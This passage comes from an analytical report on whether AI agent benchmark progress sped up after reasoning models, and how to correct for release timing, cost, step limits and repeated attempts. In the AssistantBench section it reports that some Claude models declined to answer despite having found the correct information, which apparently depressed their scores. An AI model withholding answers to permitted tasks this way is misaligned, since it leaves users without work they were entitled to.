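| Start of the earlier period | Rate up to June 2024 | Rate from June 2024 to August 2025 | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.17 units a year | 0.74 units a year | 4.5 times |
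| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.46 units a year | 0.74 units a year | 1.6 times |

Both rows use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the dividing point and GPT-5 as the end, but neither starting point is obviously right. Public models did stay flat for a year after GPT-4, but a trend that begins with GPT-4 includes that year and leaves out the large jump to GPT-4 itself. The second row covers less than four months before the dividing point. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress in data from 2023 onwards, and found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in the spring of 2024. Adding their sparser data from earlier years, which include the jump to GPT-4, reduced this to about 1.7 times.

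Among the agent benchmarks, the retail tasks of τ-bench are the most sensitive to release timing. Their early rate of 0.2 log-odds a year comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were released 14 months apart, and GPT-4 led for almost a year of that time. If GPT-4's score is instead dated to the day its lead ended, the early rate becomes about 1.0 log-odds a year, the same as the rate from 2025 to 2026. That starting date is as selective as GPT-4's release date, and the margin of error over so short a period is more than twice the rate. But the apparent acceleration on τ-bench clearly depends on how an analyst treats the period when GPT-4 led.

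The measured rate of improvement also depends on the date assigned to each model. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. The gain from o1-preview to o3 took 99 days if measured to the announcement and 216 if measured to the release, so using the announcement date more than doubles the rate. The date when training finished would be better for studying what caused a gain, but companies seldom publish it. An analyst should at least use the same kind of date throughout.

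Interpolation partly corrects for release timing by drawing a straight line from each record score to the next, instead of holding the record flat between releases. Epoch AI does this in one version of its curve-fitting study. Progress then no longer looks faster in some periods merely because they contain more releases. For GPT-4's long lead, however, interpolation only spreads the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus evenly over the year, and can't show what unreleased models the laboratories had during that time.

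### Fixed benchmarks and reruns of old models

The most direct way to correct for turnover is to calculate the trend from a fixed set of benchmarks. Based on the launch-date table, WebArena is the only agent benchmark that qualifies for that set when testing for a change in the trend in September 2024.

A fixed set also requires the tasks to stay the same. *OSWorld 2.0* handles this well by specifying the tasks, websites, code and system images for each official release, and by making corrections in a new release instead of altering an old one. The team warns against comparing scores across releases.

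Other benchmarks change with less notice. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a simple rule for detecting these changes from saved copies of a results page. It assumes a new version has begun when more than half of the models listed in both copies have changed scores and the median change is at least one percentage point. The rule would usually catch a revised set of tasks without being triggered by a single corrected score.

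Rerunning old models on new tests helps more, because it produces scores that did not exist before. *WebFovea* (2026) reproduces human-checked results for a recent web benchmark, including two agents running on GPT-4o. Those agents scored 9% and 11%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21% and Claude Opus 4.8 47%. The GPT-4o scores give this benchmark a starting level from before the transition, but one model is not enough to calculate how fast scores were rising then.

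A useful rerun would need at least three old record-holders, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would cover March 2023 to June 2024. All of them should use the same scaffold as the newer models, and none should have been used to filter the tasks. The benchmark also can't be so hard that all three score near zero. Online-Mind2Web would have been about the right difficulty, but its live websites keep changing.

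### Linking benchmarks through shared models

When no single benchmark covers the whole period, an analyst can join two of them through models that took both. Ho and colleagues do this with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the log-odds of the score are simply C − D.

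This example uses two invented benchmarks, both with α equal to 1. The old benchmark's difficulty is set at zero, and the new one's is unknown. Four models set records, one each year.

| Year | Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 30% | – | −0.85 |
| 1 | Q | 60% | 10% | 0.41 |
| 2 | R | 85% | 30% | 1.73 |
| 3 | S | – | 65% | 3.21 |

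Q and R have scores on both benchmarks. Q's log-odds are 0.41 on the old benchmark and −2.20 on the new one, a difference of 2.60. R's difference is 2.58, so the new benchmark is about 2.59 units harder. S has log-odds of 0.62 on the new benchmark. Adding 2.59 puts S at 3.21 on the common scale, which implies a score of about 96% on the old benchmark. The yearly gains in ability are nearly steady at 1.3, 1.3 and 1.5, whereas scores on the new benchmark alone rose by 20 points and then by 35.

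The differences for the two shared models are close here, which is a good sign. But suppose the makers of the new benchmark had used Q to filter the tasks, and this had lowered Q's score from 10% to 4%. Q's difference would rise to 3.58, and the average of the two to 3.08. S would then be placed at 3.70, and the gain in the last year would appear to be 2.0 instead of 1.5, a false acceleration caused by the filtering. Leaving filter models out of the link avoids this bias, as does using enough other shared models that one bad score has little effect.

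The overlap is small. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible pairs, even after dropping every model with three scores or fewer. They also found that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well on them. The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced 13 additions to its collection, seven of which feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, so estimates for old models can shift slightly.

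There is some evidence that linking benchmarks works for agents. *Messier* (2026), a collection of task-level agent results, placed models from different benchmarks on one scale using a similar formula. Across 74 models, its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This supports the order of the models, but a rate of progress depends on the distances between their scores, which a rank correlation doesn't test.

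The distances are right only if the relationship between the benchmarks stays the same over time. If it drifts, for example because developers start training for one of the benchmarks, the drift would look exactly like a change in the pace of progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, links older and newer models through ten benchmarks that have scores from both groups and still distinguish between recent models. It then tests whether those benchmarks have drifted.

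A new kind of model could also make the link between benchmarks inaccurate just when it is most needed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tried to predict how well models would do on hard tasks from how they solved easy ones. Its best method, in which a language model compared pairs of solutions, cut the prediction error fivefold overall. But when calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which were better at hard tasks than their work on easy ones suggested. This method differs from linking scores, but a link based only on older models could fail in a similar way. For agent benchmarks, the shared models should include both reasoning and non-reasoning ones, and the analyst should check that both groups give the same difference in difficulty.

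Even when benchmarks are linked well, an acceleration is hard to confirm. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

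## Holding cost and computation constant

Record scores on agent benchmarks rose partly because developers let agents do more work per task. Agents also improved considerably at a fixed cost in 2025 and 2026. But the published cost comparisons leave out the agents that held the records in 2024, so they can't show whether progress at a fixed cost sped up after reasoning models arrived.

### Comparing two dates at the same budget

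Suppose an agent passes 40% of a benchmark's tasks at a cost of $1 per task, and a year later its developer reports 55%. If the new agent also costs $1 per task, users get more for their money. But if the developer got 55% by running the old agent five times on each task and picking the best result, anyone could have bought the same score a year earlier for $5 per task. The higher score may still be useful, but it doesn't show that the model improved, and such gains end when users will no longer pay for them.

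The Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost separates the two cases. An agent is on the frontier if every more accurate agent costs more and every cheaper agent is less accurate. The invented example below gives the best score available at each budget in two different years.

| Budget per task | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 30% | 45% |
| $1 | 40% | 55% |
| $10 | 50% | 70% |
| $100 | 50% | 80% |

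The record score rose from 50% to 80%. Of those 30 points, 20 are available at $10 per task, and the other 10 require a larger budget.

An analyst can compare two dates by setting a budget and finding the best score achieved within it by the agents available at each date. Repeating the comparison at several budgets is useful because progress may be faster at some prices than at others. Testing for acceleration requires at least three dates, because two give only one rate of improvement.

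### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. It recorded the cost of every run, and the 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000 in total. The team ran everything through the same software and left out a τ-bench scaffold that leaked answers.

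More expensive runs often scored no higher than cheaper ones. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier of cost and score on only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier on seven.

The team ran four models at two reasoning-effort settings each, which gave 36 comparisons across benchmarks and scaffolds. More effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them, which suggests that it had no consistent benefit at these settings. This is only weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, because about 18 of the 36 would come out that way if effort made no difference and there were no ties, and most results came from a single run. For the Claude models, the "high" setting was a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not hold for the much larger budgets behind recent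 record scores.

Accuracy rose with token use on six of the nine benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the finding on effort, because it compares different models, and a better model may also work for longer. If each benchmark were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, at least six would show a rise about 25% of the time, so the result could also be chance.

Neither result measures what reasoning training contributed. A reasoning model on a low setting has had the same training as on a high one.

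### Online-Mind2Web with prices attached

The leaderboard's results on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, show how much the scaffold matters. These are eight of the 22 runs:

| Scaffold | Model | Score | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | $926 | $3.09 |
| Browser-Use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 39.3% | $1,152 | $3.84 |
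| Browser-Use | GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | $237 | $0.79 |
| Browser-Use | GPT-5 | 32.0% | $736 | $2.45 |
| Browser-Use | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | $9 | $0.03 |
| SeeAct | GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | $0.57 |
| SeeAct | GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | $271 | $0.90 |
| SeeAct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | $292 | $0.97 |

Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning effort cost 24% more and raised its score by one point, or three tasks. The full results contain six such comparisons, from three models in two scaffolds. Higher effort added 0.7 points on average and raised the cost by 2% to 48%.

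Whether a reasoning model scored highest under a limit of $1 per task depended on which of the two scaffolds was used. In Browser-Use, the best model under that limit was GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. It came within 2 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about a quarter of the cost, and it beat GPT-5, a reasoning model that cost three times as much, by 4 points. In SeeAct, GPT-5 was the best model under $1 and beat GPT-4.1 by 12 points.

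A buyer can reasonably compare GPT-5 in SeeAct with Claude in Browser-Use, because both are complete products with a price and a score. But that comparison can't show whether the model, its reasoning or the scaffold caused any difference. Only running the models in the same scaffold can isolate the model's effect, and even then the result may apply only to that scaffold.

In October 2026, the leaderboard team announced on its *Online Mind2Web* page that its software had counted some responses twice, which doubled the reported costs of only some models. The team has not yet corrected the figures. Cost ratios below two between different models are therefore unreliable, including the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 in SeeAct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported cost in Browser-Use was 3.9 times GPT-4.1's, but the true ratio could be as low as 2.0. The costs also don't account for the discounts that companies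 give when an agent resends the same text.

Every model in these results was released between January and August 2025. GPT-4.1 lacks reasoning training, but it came out seven months after o1-preview and may have benefited from other advances. Comparing it with GPT-5 therefore shows how two kinds of model differ rather than how scores changed between the periods before and after reasoning models.

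GPT-4o is the obvious 2024 baseline. It scored about 30% in both scaffolds when people graded it, but Steel.dev lists no cost for those runs. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached nearly the same score for about 3 cents per task, according to an automatic grader. If GPT-4o cost far more, the cost of reaching that score fell a lot between 2024 and early 2025, even though the score itself didn't rise.

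### Later agents at similar cost

Princeton University's *HAL*, the live version of the leaderboard, added a few later models before the team paused updates to work on reliability. The most useful comparison is between two Claude models on GAIA, which tests general assistants on practical questions, because both used the same scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning, from February 2025, scored 64.2% for $122, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, scored 74.5% for $178. That is a gain of about 0.8 log-odds a year with a moderate rise in cost. With 165 questions, the 10-point gain is barely larger than its 95% margin of error.

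Holding cost constant can also make progress look faster. On CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the original code. The best score rose from 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later. But Opus 4.1 cost $9.16 per paper, while Opus 4.5 cost $1.94. Among the agents that Kapoor and colleagues had tested, the best score for under $2 per paper was 37.8%. The gain was 40 points at that budget, compared with 27 points when cost is ignored. Opus 4.5 also used a different scaffold, Claude Code, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the model.

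A newer model can cost more and score lower. Princeton University's *AssistantBench* page reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.1% on 33 time-consuming web tasks, at a cost of $76. OpenAI's o3, released five months earlier, scored 38.8% for $15 in the same scaffold. The benchmark instructs agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some Claude models declined to answer even when they had found the right information. Sonnet 4.5's low score may therefore reflect caution more than poor browsing.

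*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison across 2026 models. It tested 56 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, with identical virtual machines. Scores include partial credit. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 59.6% at $0.81 per task on its highest setting, while the later Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at $0.11 on its lowest. Extra spending can't explain this 32-point gain, which has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, because the later model cost less per task.

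The effect of reasoning effort varied greatly with task difficulty. The table gives Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on OSWorld and on 52 of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

| Effort | OSWorld | Cost per task | OSWorld 2.0 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91.6% | $0.11 | 35.3% | $1.88 |
| Medium | 91.6% | $0.22 | 59.9% | $2.91 |
| High | 87.6% | $0.35 | 60.2% | $5.02 |

On the harder tasks, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium added 25 points and increased the cost by about 55%. Raising it to high added almost no further points. Testing only one setting would therefore have been misleading about what the model could do at a given price.

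More reasoning can save money. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% on OSWorld at $1.40 per task with low reasoning effort, and 57.6% at $0.59 with medium. On low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations, and used 56 model calls per task, compared with 33 on medium.

The average cost per task also doesn't show how much agents spend on failures. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, the average cost across models was about $48 per task, and between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. Capping spending on each task might therefore save a lot of money while losing few successes, so a comparison should specify whether its budget is a cap or an average.

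Models may rank differently on cost for buyers who need reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about 13 cents, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When total spending was instead divided by the number of tasks a model solved all 20 times, GPT-5.4 was the cheapest, Astra came second and Sol third.

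### Step limits on OSWorld

Developers raised OSWorld's step limits while reasoning models were spreading. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) lists the step limits of 16 agents. Those running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o had 15 steps, and newer ones had 50 or 100. The extra steps could therefore account for part of the rise in scores.

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect, because it tests the same models with both limits on 110 OSWorld tasks:

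| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.2% | 55.9% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 63.8% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.9% | 75.3% | 0.32 |

At 1.5 log-odds a year, close to the long-run pace of the OSWorld record, these gains equal one to three months of progress. When the models also had relevant tutorials, the extra steps added only 2 to 3 points, probably because the agents wasted fewer of their first 15 steps.

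Correcting for step limits makes early progress on OSWorld look slower. GPT-4 set the April 2024 record of 12.2% with 15 steps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 22.0% that October when allowed more steps. If extra steps had helped GPT-4 as much as they helped the Qwen models, it would have scored 14 to 16%. The rate of improvement from April to October 2024 would then be 0.7 to 1.0 log-odds a year instead of 1.3, compared with 1.4 from January to September 2025. Step limits may have hidden an acceleration, but the sampling error is too large to establish one.

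GPT-4 might not have benefited, though, since weak agents often can't use extra steps. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B on a set of Windows tasks. The model scored 11.3% with 15 steps, 14.9% with 30 and 11.9% with 50. A stronger agent, PC Agent-E, scored 26.9%, 36.0% and 31.4% with the same numbers of steps. With 50 steps, both agents often failed to detect that they had finished and kept going until they undid their own work.

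Agents improved partly by getting better at using a large number of steps. OpenAI reported that its Computer-Using Agent scored higher when it was allowed more steps. Testing every agent with a limit of 15 steps would hide this ability, while testing each with its developer's preferred limit would make it hard to separate the agent's ability from the effect of a higher limit. Testing each agent at several limits avoids both problems.

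Once an agent has enough steps, a higher limit matters less. *OS-Symphony* (2026) lists the Agent S3 framework using GPT-5 at 54.1% with a 50-step limit and 56.6% with a 100-step limit. The paper's own agent finished most tasks, successfully or not, within 15 steps.

Some of the extra steps were also unnecessary. *OSWorld-Human* recalculates the scores, giving less credit for a success when the agent used more steps than a person needed. The best ordinary score it lists rose from 11.7% for the GPT-4 generation to 41.4% for the agents of early 2025, but the best adjusted score rose only from 8.5% to 15.6%.

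### Repeated attempts and teams of agents

If an agent has a 30% chance of passing a task, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. To benefit from this, the developer needs a way to pick out the successful attempt without seeing the benchmark's answer.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested having an agent attempt each task several times. One model summarized what each attempt changed on the computer, and another compared the summaries and chose the best attempt. With ten attempts per OSWorld task, GPT-5's score rose from 62.6% to 69.9%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. Each gain equals about three months of progress at 1.5 log-odds a year, but the method cost more than ten times as much as a single attempt.

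The score depended on how the team chose among attempts. When the team instead used a version of WebJudge, the automatic grader from Online-Mind2Web, to choose among ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, the score was 50.4%, hardly better than a single attempt.

The same work shows that a better scaffold can raise scores while reducing computation. With GPT-5, the team's new Agent S3 framework scored 62.6%, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, and made less than half as many model calls. Agent S3 let the agent write code and removed a separate planning model. Such gains are real progress at a fixed budget, even though the model stayed the same.

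Repeated attempts now help less on these tasks because strong agents are more consistent. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on low effort five times on each of their 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 87.2% of the tasks on an average attempt and 88.0% at least once in five attempts. It failed the other six tasks every time, and more such attempts are unlikely to solve them.

Tree search can also raise an agent's score. The agent explores several possible sequences of actions and develops the most promising ones. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports 77.3% on OSWorld with GPT-5.2, using up to 20 rounds of search. OpenAI reported 47.3% for the same model. The scaffolds differ in other ways, so the search probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The 77.3% was also higher than the February 2026 record for a model tested by its developer, 72.7%. Including such systems in the record series from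 then on would create a jump not caused by a new model.

Teams of agents working in parallel also score higher on BrowseComp. Steel.dev gives single-agent and team scores for several models, including these five:

| Model | One agent | Team | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 0.4 |
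| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 0.6 |

Using a team of agents raises BrowseComp scores by the equivalent of one to five months of progress at the benchmark's usual pace of 1.5 log-odds a year. GPT-5.6 Sol used four agents. Using a team differs slightly from repeating an attempt because the agents can divide up the search, but both use more computation on each question.

Even a single agent can use a great deal of computation. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% at maximum effort with a budget of 10 million tokens. At its list price of $5 per million input tokens, an attempt that used the whole budget would cost at least $50 before discounts. Anthropic's score is therefore evidence of what the model can do with almost no limit on spending, and the model would probably score lower with a budget of $1 per question.

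### When dollars and tokens disagree

A dollar budget reflects what users pay, but prices can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues' run of o3 in SeeAct scored 39.0% and cost $259 at September 2025 prices. It would have cost about $1,294 at the launch price. The price cut made o3 five times as efficient per dollar without changing its answers or the number of tokens it used.

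The choice of price list also affects comparisons between models. In SeeAct, o3 cost 1.5 times as much as GPT-5 at September 2025 prices, but 7.6 times as much with o3 at its launch price. Progress between April and August 2025 therefore looks much faster with each model's launch price than with a single price list. Launch prices are the right ones for users at the time, but they are a misleading measure of technical progress because a price cut may come from competition or a lower profit margin as well as from more efficient computing.

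Token counts have the opposite weakness, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. According to Steel.dev, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which used 4.9 times as many tokens. But each Mythos Preview token cost five times as much, so the two models cost about the same per question if they used a similar mix of input and output tokens.

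Cost and token use can rank models in opposite orders. In *DataSpace* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol used 74% fewer tokens than Grok 4.5 but cost more per task ($0.200 compared with $0.169). Their accuracy scores were within 2 points of each other.

Computation would be the best measure for separating better models from larger budgets, but companies rarely publish how much computation a model uses per token. The next best option is to report dollars, tokens and steps together, and to trust a result more when they agree. All three agree for the two Gemini Flash models on OSWorld, where the later model cost 87% less per task, generated 70% fewer tokens and made half as many model calls, while scoring 32 points higher.

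## Checking the result against broader measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon cover years that most agent benchmarks miss. Both rose faster after 2024 than before, but estimates of the new pace range from about a third faster to more than twice as fast. Much of the disagreement comes from the period between March 2023 and February 2024, when the best public models barely improved.

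### How the two measures work

The ECI builds on the logistic formula of Ho and colleagues, in which a score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model doesn't need scores on every benchmark, but Epoch AI normally requires at least four. The unit is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores exactly 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores exactly 150, so 20 points is the progress between those two releases.

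*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that an agent completes half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve, which can be written as

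p = σ(β log₂(h / t)).

σ again turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the agent's horizon. β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. With that β, an agent with a one-hour horizon would pass 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

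Doubling the horizon adds β to the log-odds of success on every task. The log-odds therefore rise at a steady rate if the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and their rise accelerates if the doublings come closer together.

The curve doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

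### Epoch AI's three estimates

Epoch AI's first estimate used record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting bent line rises by 8.3 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 a year afterwards, a speed-up of 1.9 times. To see how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI refitted the line to random resamples of the data, which gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The bent line had a better BIC than a straight one in about 80% of 2,000 resamples of the record scores.

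Epoch AI also found a bend in METR's time horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024.

Some of the data behind the first estimate are weak. Four of the 17 records predate GPT-4, when few models had been tested on enough benchmarks. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5, for example, runs from 104 to 122. Another record, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, probably has the wrong date. The data date a score of 132.3 to May 2024, but Epoch AI's later table gives nearly the same score to the September version and only 127.2 to the May version. This error would make the 2024 rise look slightly earlier than it was. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

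The second estimate, from April 2026, was a much broader test. Epoch AI used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code

It fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, one could bend, and one gave reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines. The other five curved upwards, ranging from slight acceleration to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

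The results could also depend on which models are included, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: only record-setting models, all the main numbered releases from three large companies, the best score available on each day, and daily scores with straight lines connecting the records. For each version, it ranked the curves by how well they predicted later data, then removed single models or blocks of days to check whether the best curve changed.

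Three of the four measures accelerated in all four versions of the data. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. For any single measure, though, several of the upward-curving lines predicted about as well, so the precise rate remains uncertain.

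WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so they could easily have missed an acceleration.

None of the eight curves allowed for a jump while keeping the rate of improvement fixed, so the study is much better evidence of some change than of a permanent change in pace.

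The third estimate directly compares reasoning models with other models, using ECI data from September 2026. Record scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. Taken at face value, these figures mean that reasoning models improved more than twice as fast.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4. These are some of the record scores for non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's table:

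| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |

The record for non-reasoning models rose by 0.3 points in the first year and 11.1 in the second. A straight line through all ten of these records rises by 6.4 points a year, which doesn't fit either year.

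Removing only GPT-4 raises the rate to 10.8 points a year, and the remaining nine scores all lie within a point of the line. The reasoning models' rate depends much less on the starting point. Removing the first of these models, o1-mini, lowers it only from 14.2 to 13.9.

| Records used for the earlier rate | Earlier rate | Later rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
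| Non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 times |
| Non-reasoning models, from Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 times |

Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 3 Opus is a neutral starting point, as was also the case with the ability estimates from Ho and colleagues. The first row includes both the large jump to GPT-4 and the year of slow progress after it, but it relies on the poorly measured early models.

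The jump depends less on this choice. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.9 points above the line that starts with Claude 3 Opus. That gap equals four to five months of progress at either line's rate.

There is also some evidence that the rate changed when GPT-4 is left out. A fit with the same rate for both kinds of model and a jump between them has a BIC of 12.7, compared with 5.6 for separate rates. A lower BIC is better, so the comparison supports a modest increase in pace as well as a jump.

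That comparison ignores the uncertainty in the ECI scores. If the errors in two models' scores are independent, the gain from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 could be anywhere from about 7 to 16 points, a range that includes the reasoning models' 14 points a year. In the slow year, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 6.

The ECI is therefore stronger evidence for a jump of about 5 points than for a doubling of the rate. The human-graded scores on Online-Mind2Web followed a similar pattern, jumping in early 2025 and then rising at an ordinary pace.

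### Time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena

Few of the benchmarks behind these estimates involve using a computer, though the nine benchmarks METR compared in July 2025 included OSWorld and WebArena.

Horizons on the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning. Agents' horizons in software and reasoning were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On the computer-use benchmarks, horizons were a few minutes at most but grew at similar rates. METR put computer use about two years behind software and reasoning. Poor mouse control may be one reason, since inaccurate clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures that OSWorld's makers examined. But it can't easily explain the short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read the page as text.

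The computer-use horizons depend on an assumed value of β. METR could estimate β for benchmarks that report results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that β was 0.6, the average from its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce each score.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. OSWorld's median task takes a person 112 seconds. METR divided human times by the students' success rate of 72.36%, because a task that people often fail is harder than its time suggests. That gives 155 seconds. If every task had that length, the scores for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would imply these horizons:

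| Assumed β | Horizon at 38.1% (Jan 2025) | Horizon at 61.4% (Sep 2025) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88 seconds | 265 seconds | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 50 seconds | 452 seconds | 9 times |

Halving β doubles the estimated number of doublings, so the estimated growth rate on OSWorld depends partly on the value assumed for β. METR checked its method on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found that assuming a β of 0.6 made growth look too fast because the true value was much higher. METR describes its uncertainty about OSWorld as high and treats the result from any single benchmark as noisy.

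The assumption matters less for judging whether progress accelerated, because it affects the early and late periods alike. But the OSWorld horizon adds no independent evidence of acceleration, because it is the benchmark's percentage score in other units and has the same shortage of scores from before September 2024. METR's study is useful mainly for showing that computer use was not improving much more slowly than programming.

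### Objections to treating the measures as confirmation

The ECI and METR's time horizon are not fully independent, because they rank many of the same models. An unusually strong or late release therefore affects both. METR's horizons also rose slowly for a time after GPT-4. In the data Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and a newer version reached 8.6 minutes that November. No model beat that until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024.

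From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 258 days. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, it doubled every 144 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. If the earlier period starts in November 2023 instead, its doubling time is 202 days and the speed-up falls to 1.4 times. Including the slow period therefore exaggerates the acceleration on both measures, but some acceleration remains on both without it.

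Other analyses also find a moderate speed-up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times for time horizons of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025, which makes early 2025 roughly 50% faster than the long-run trend. Some forecasts had allowed for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's was just over two hours.

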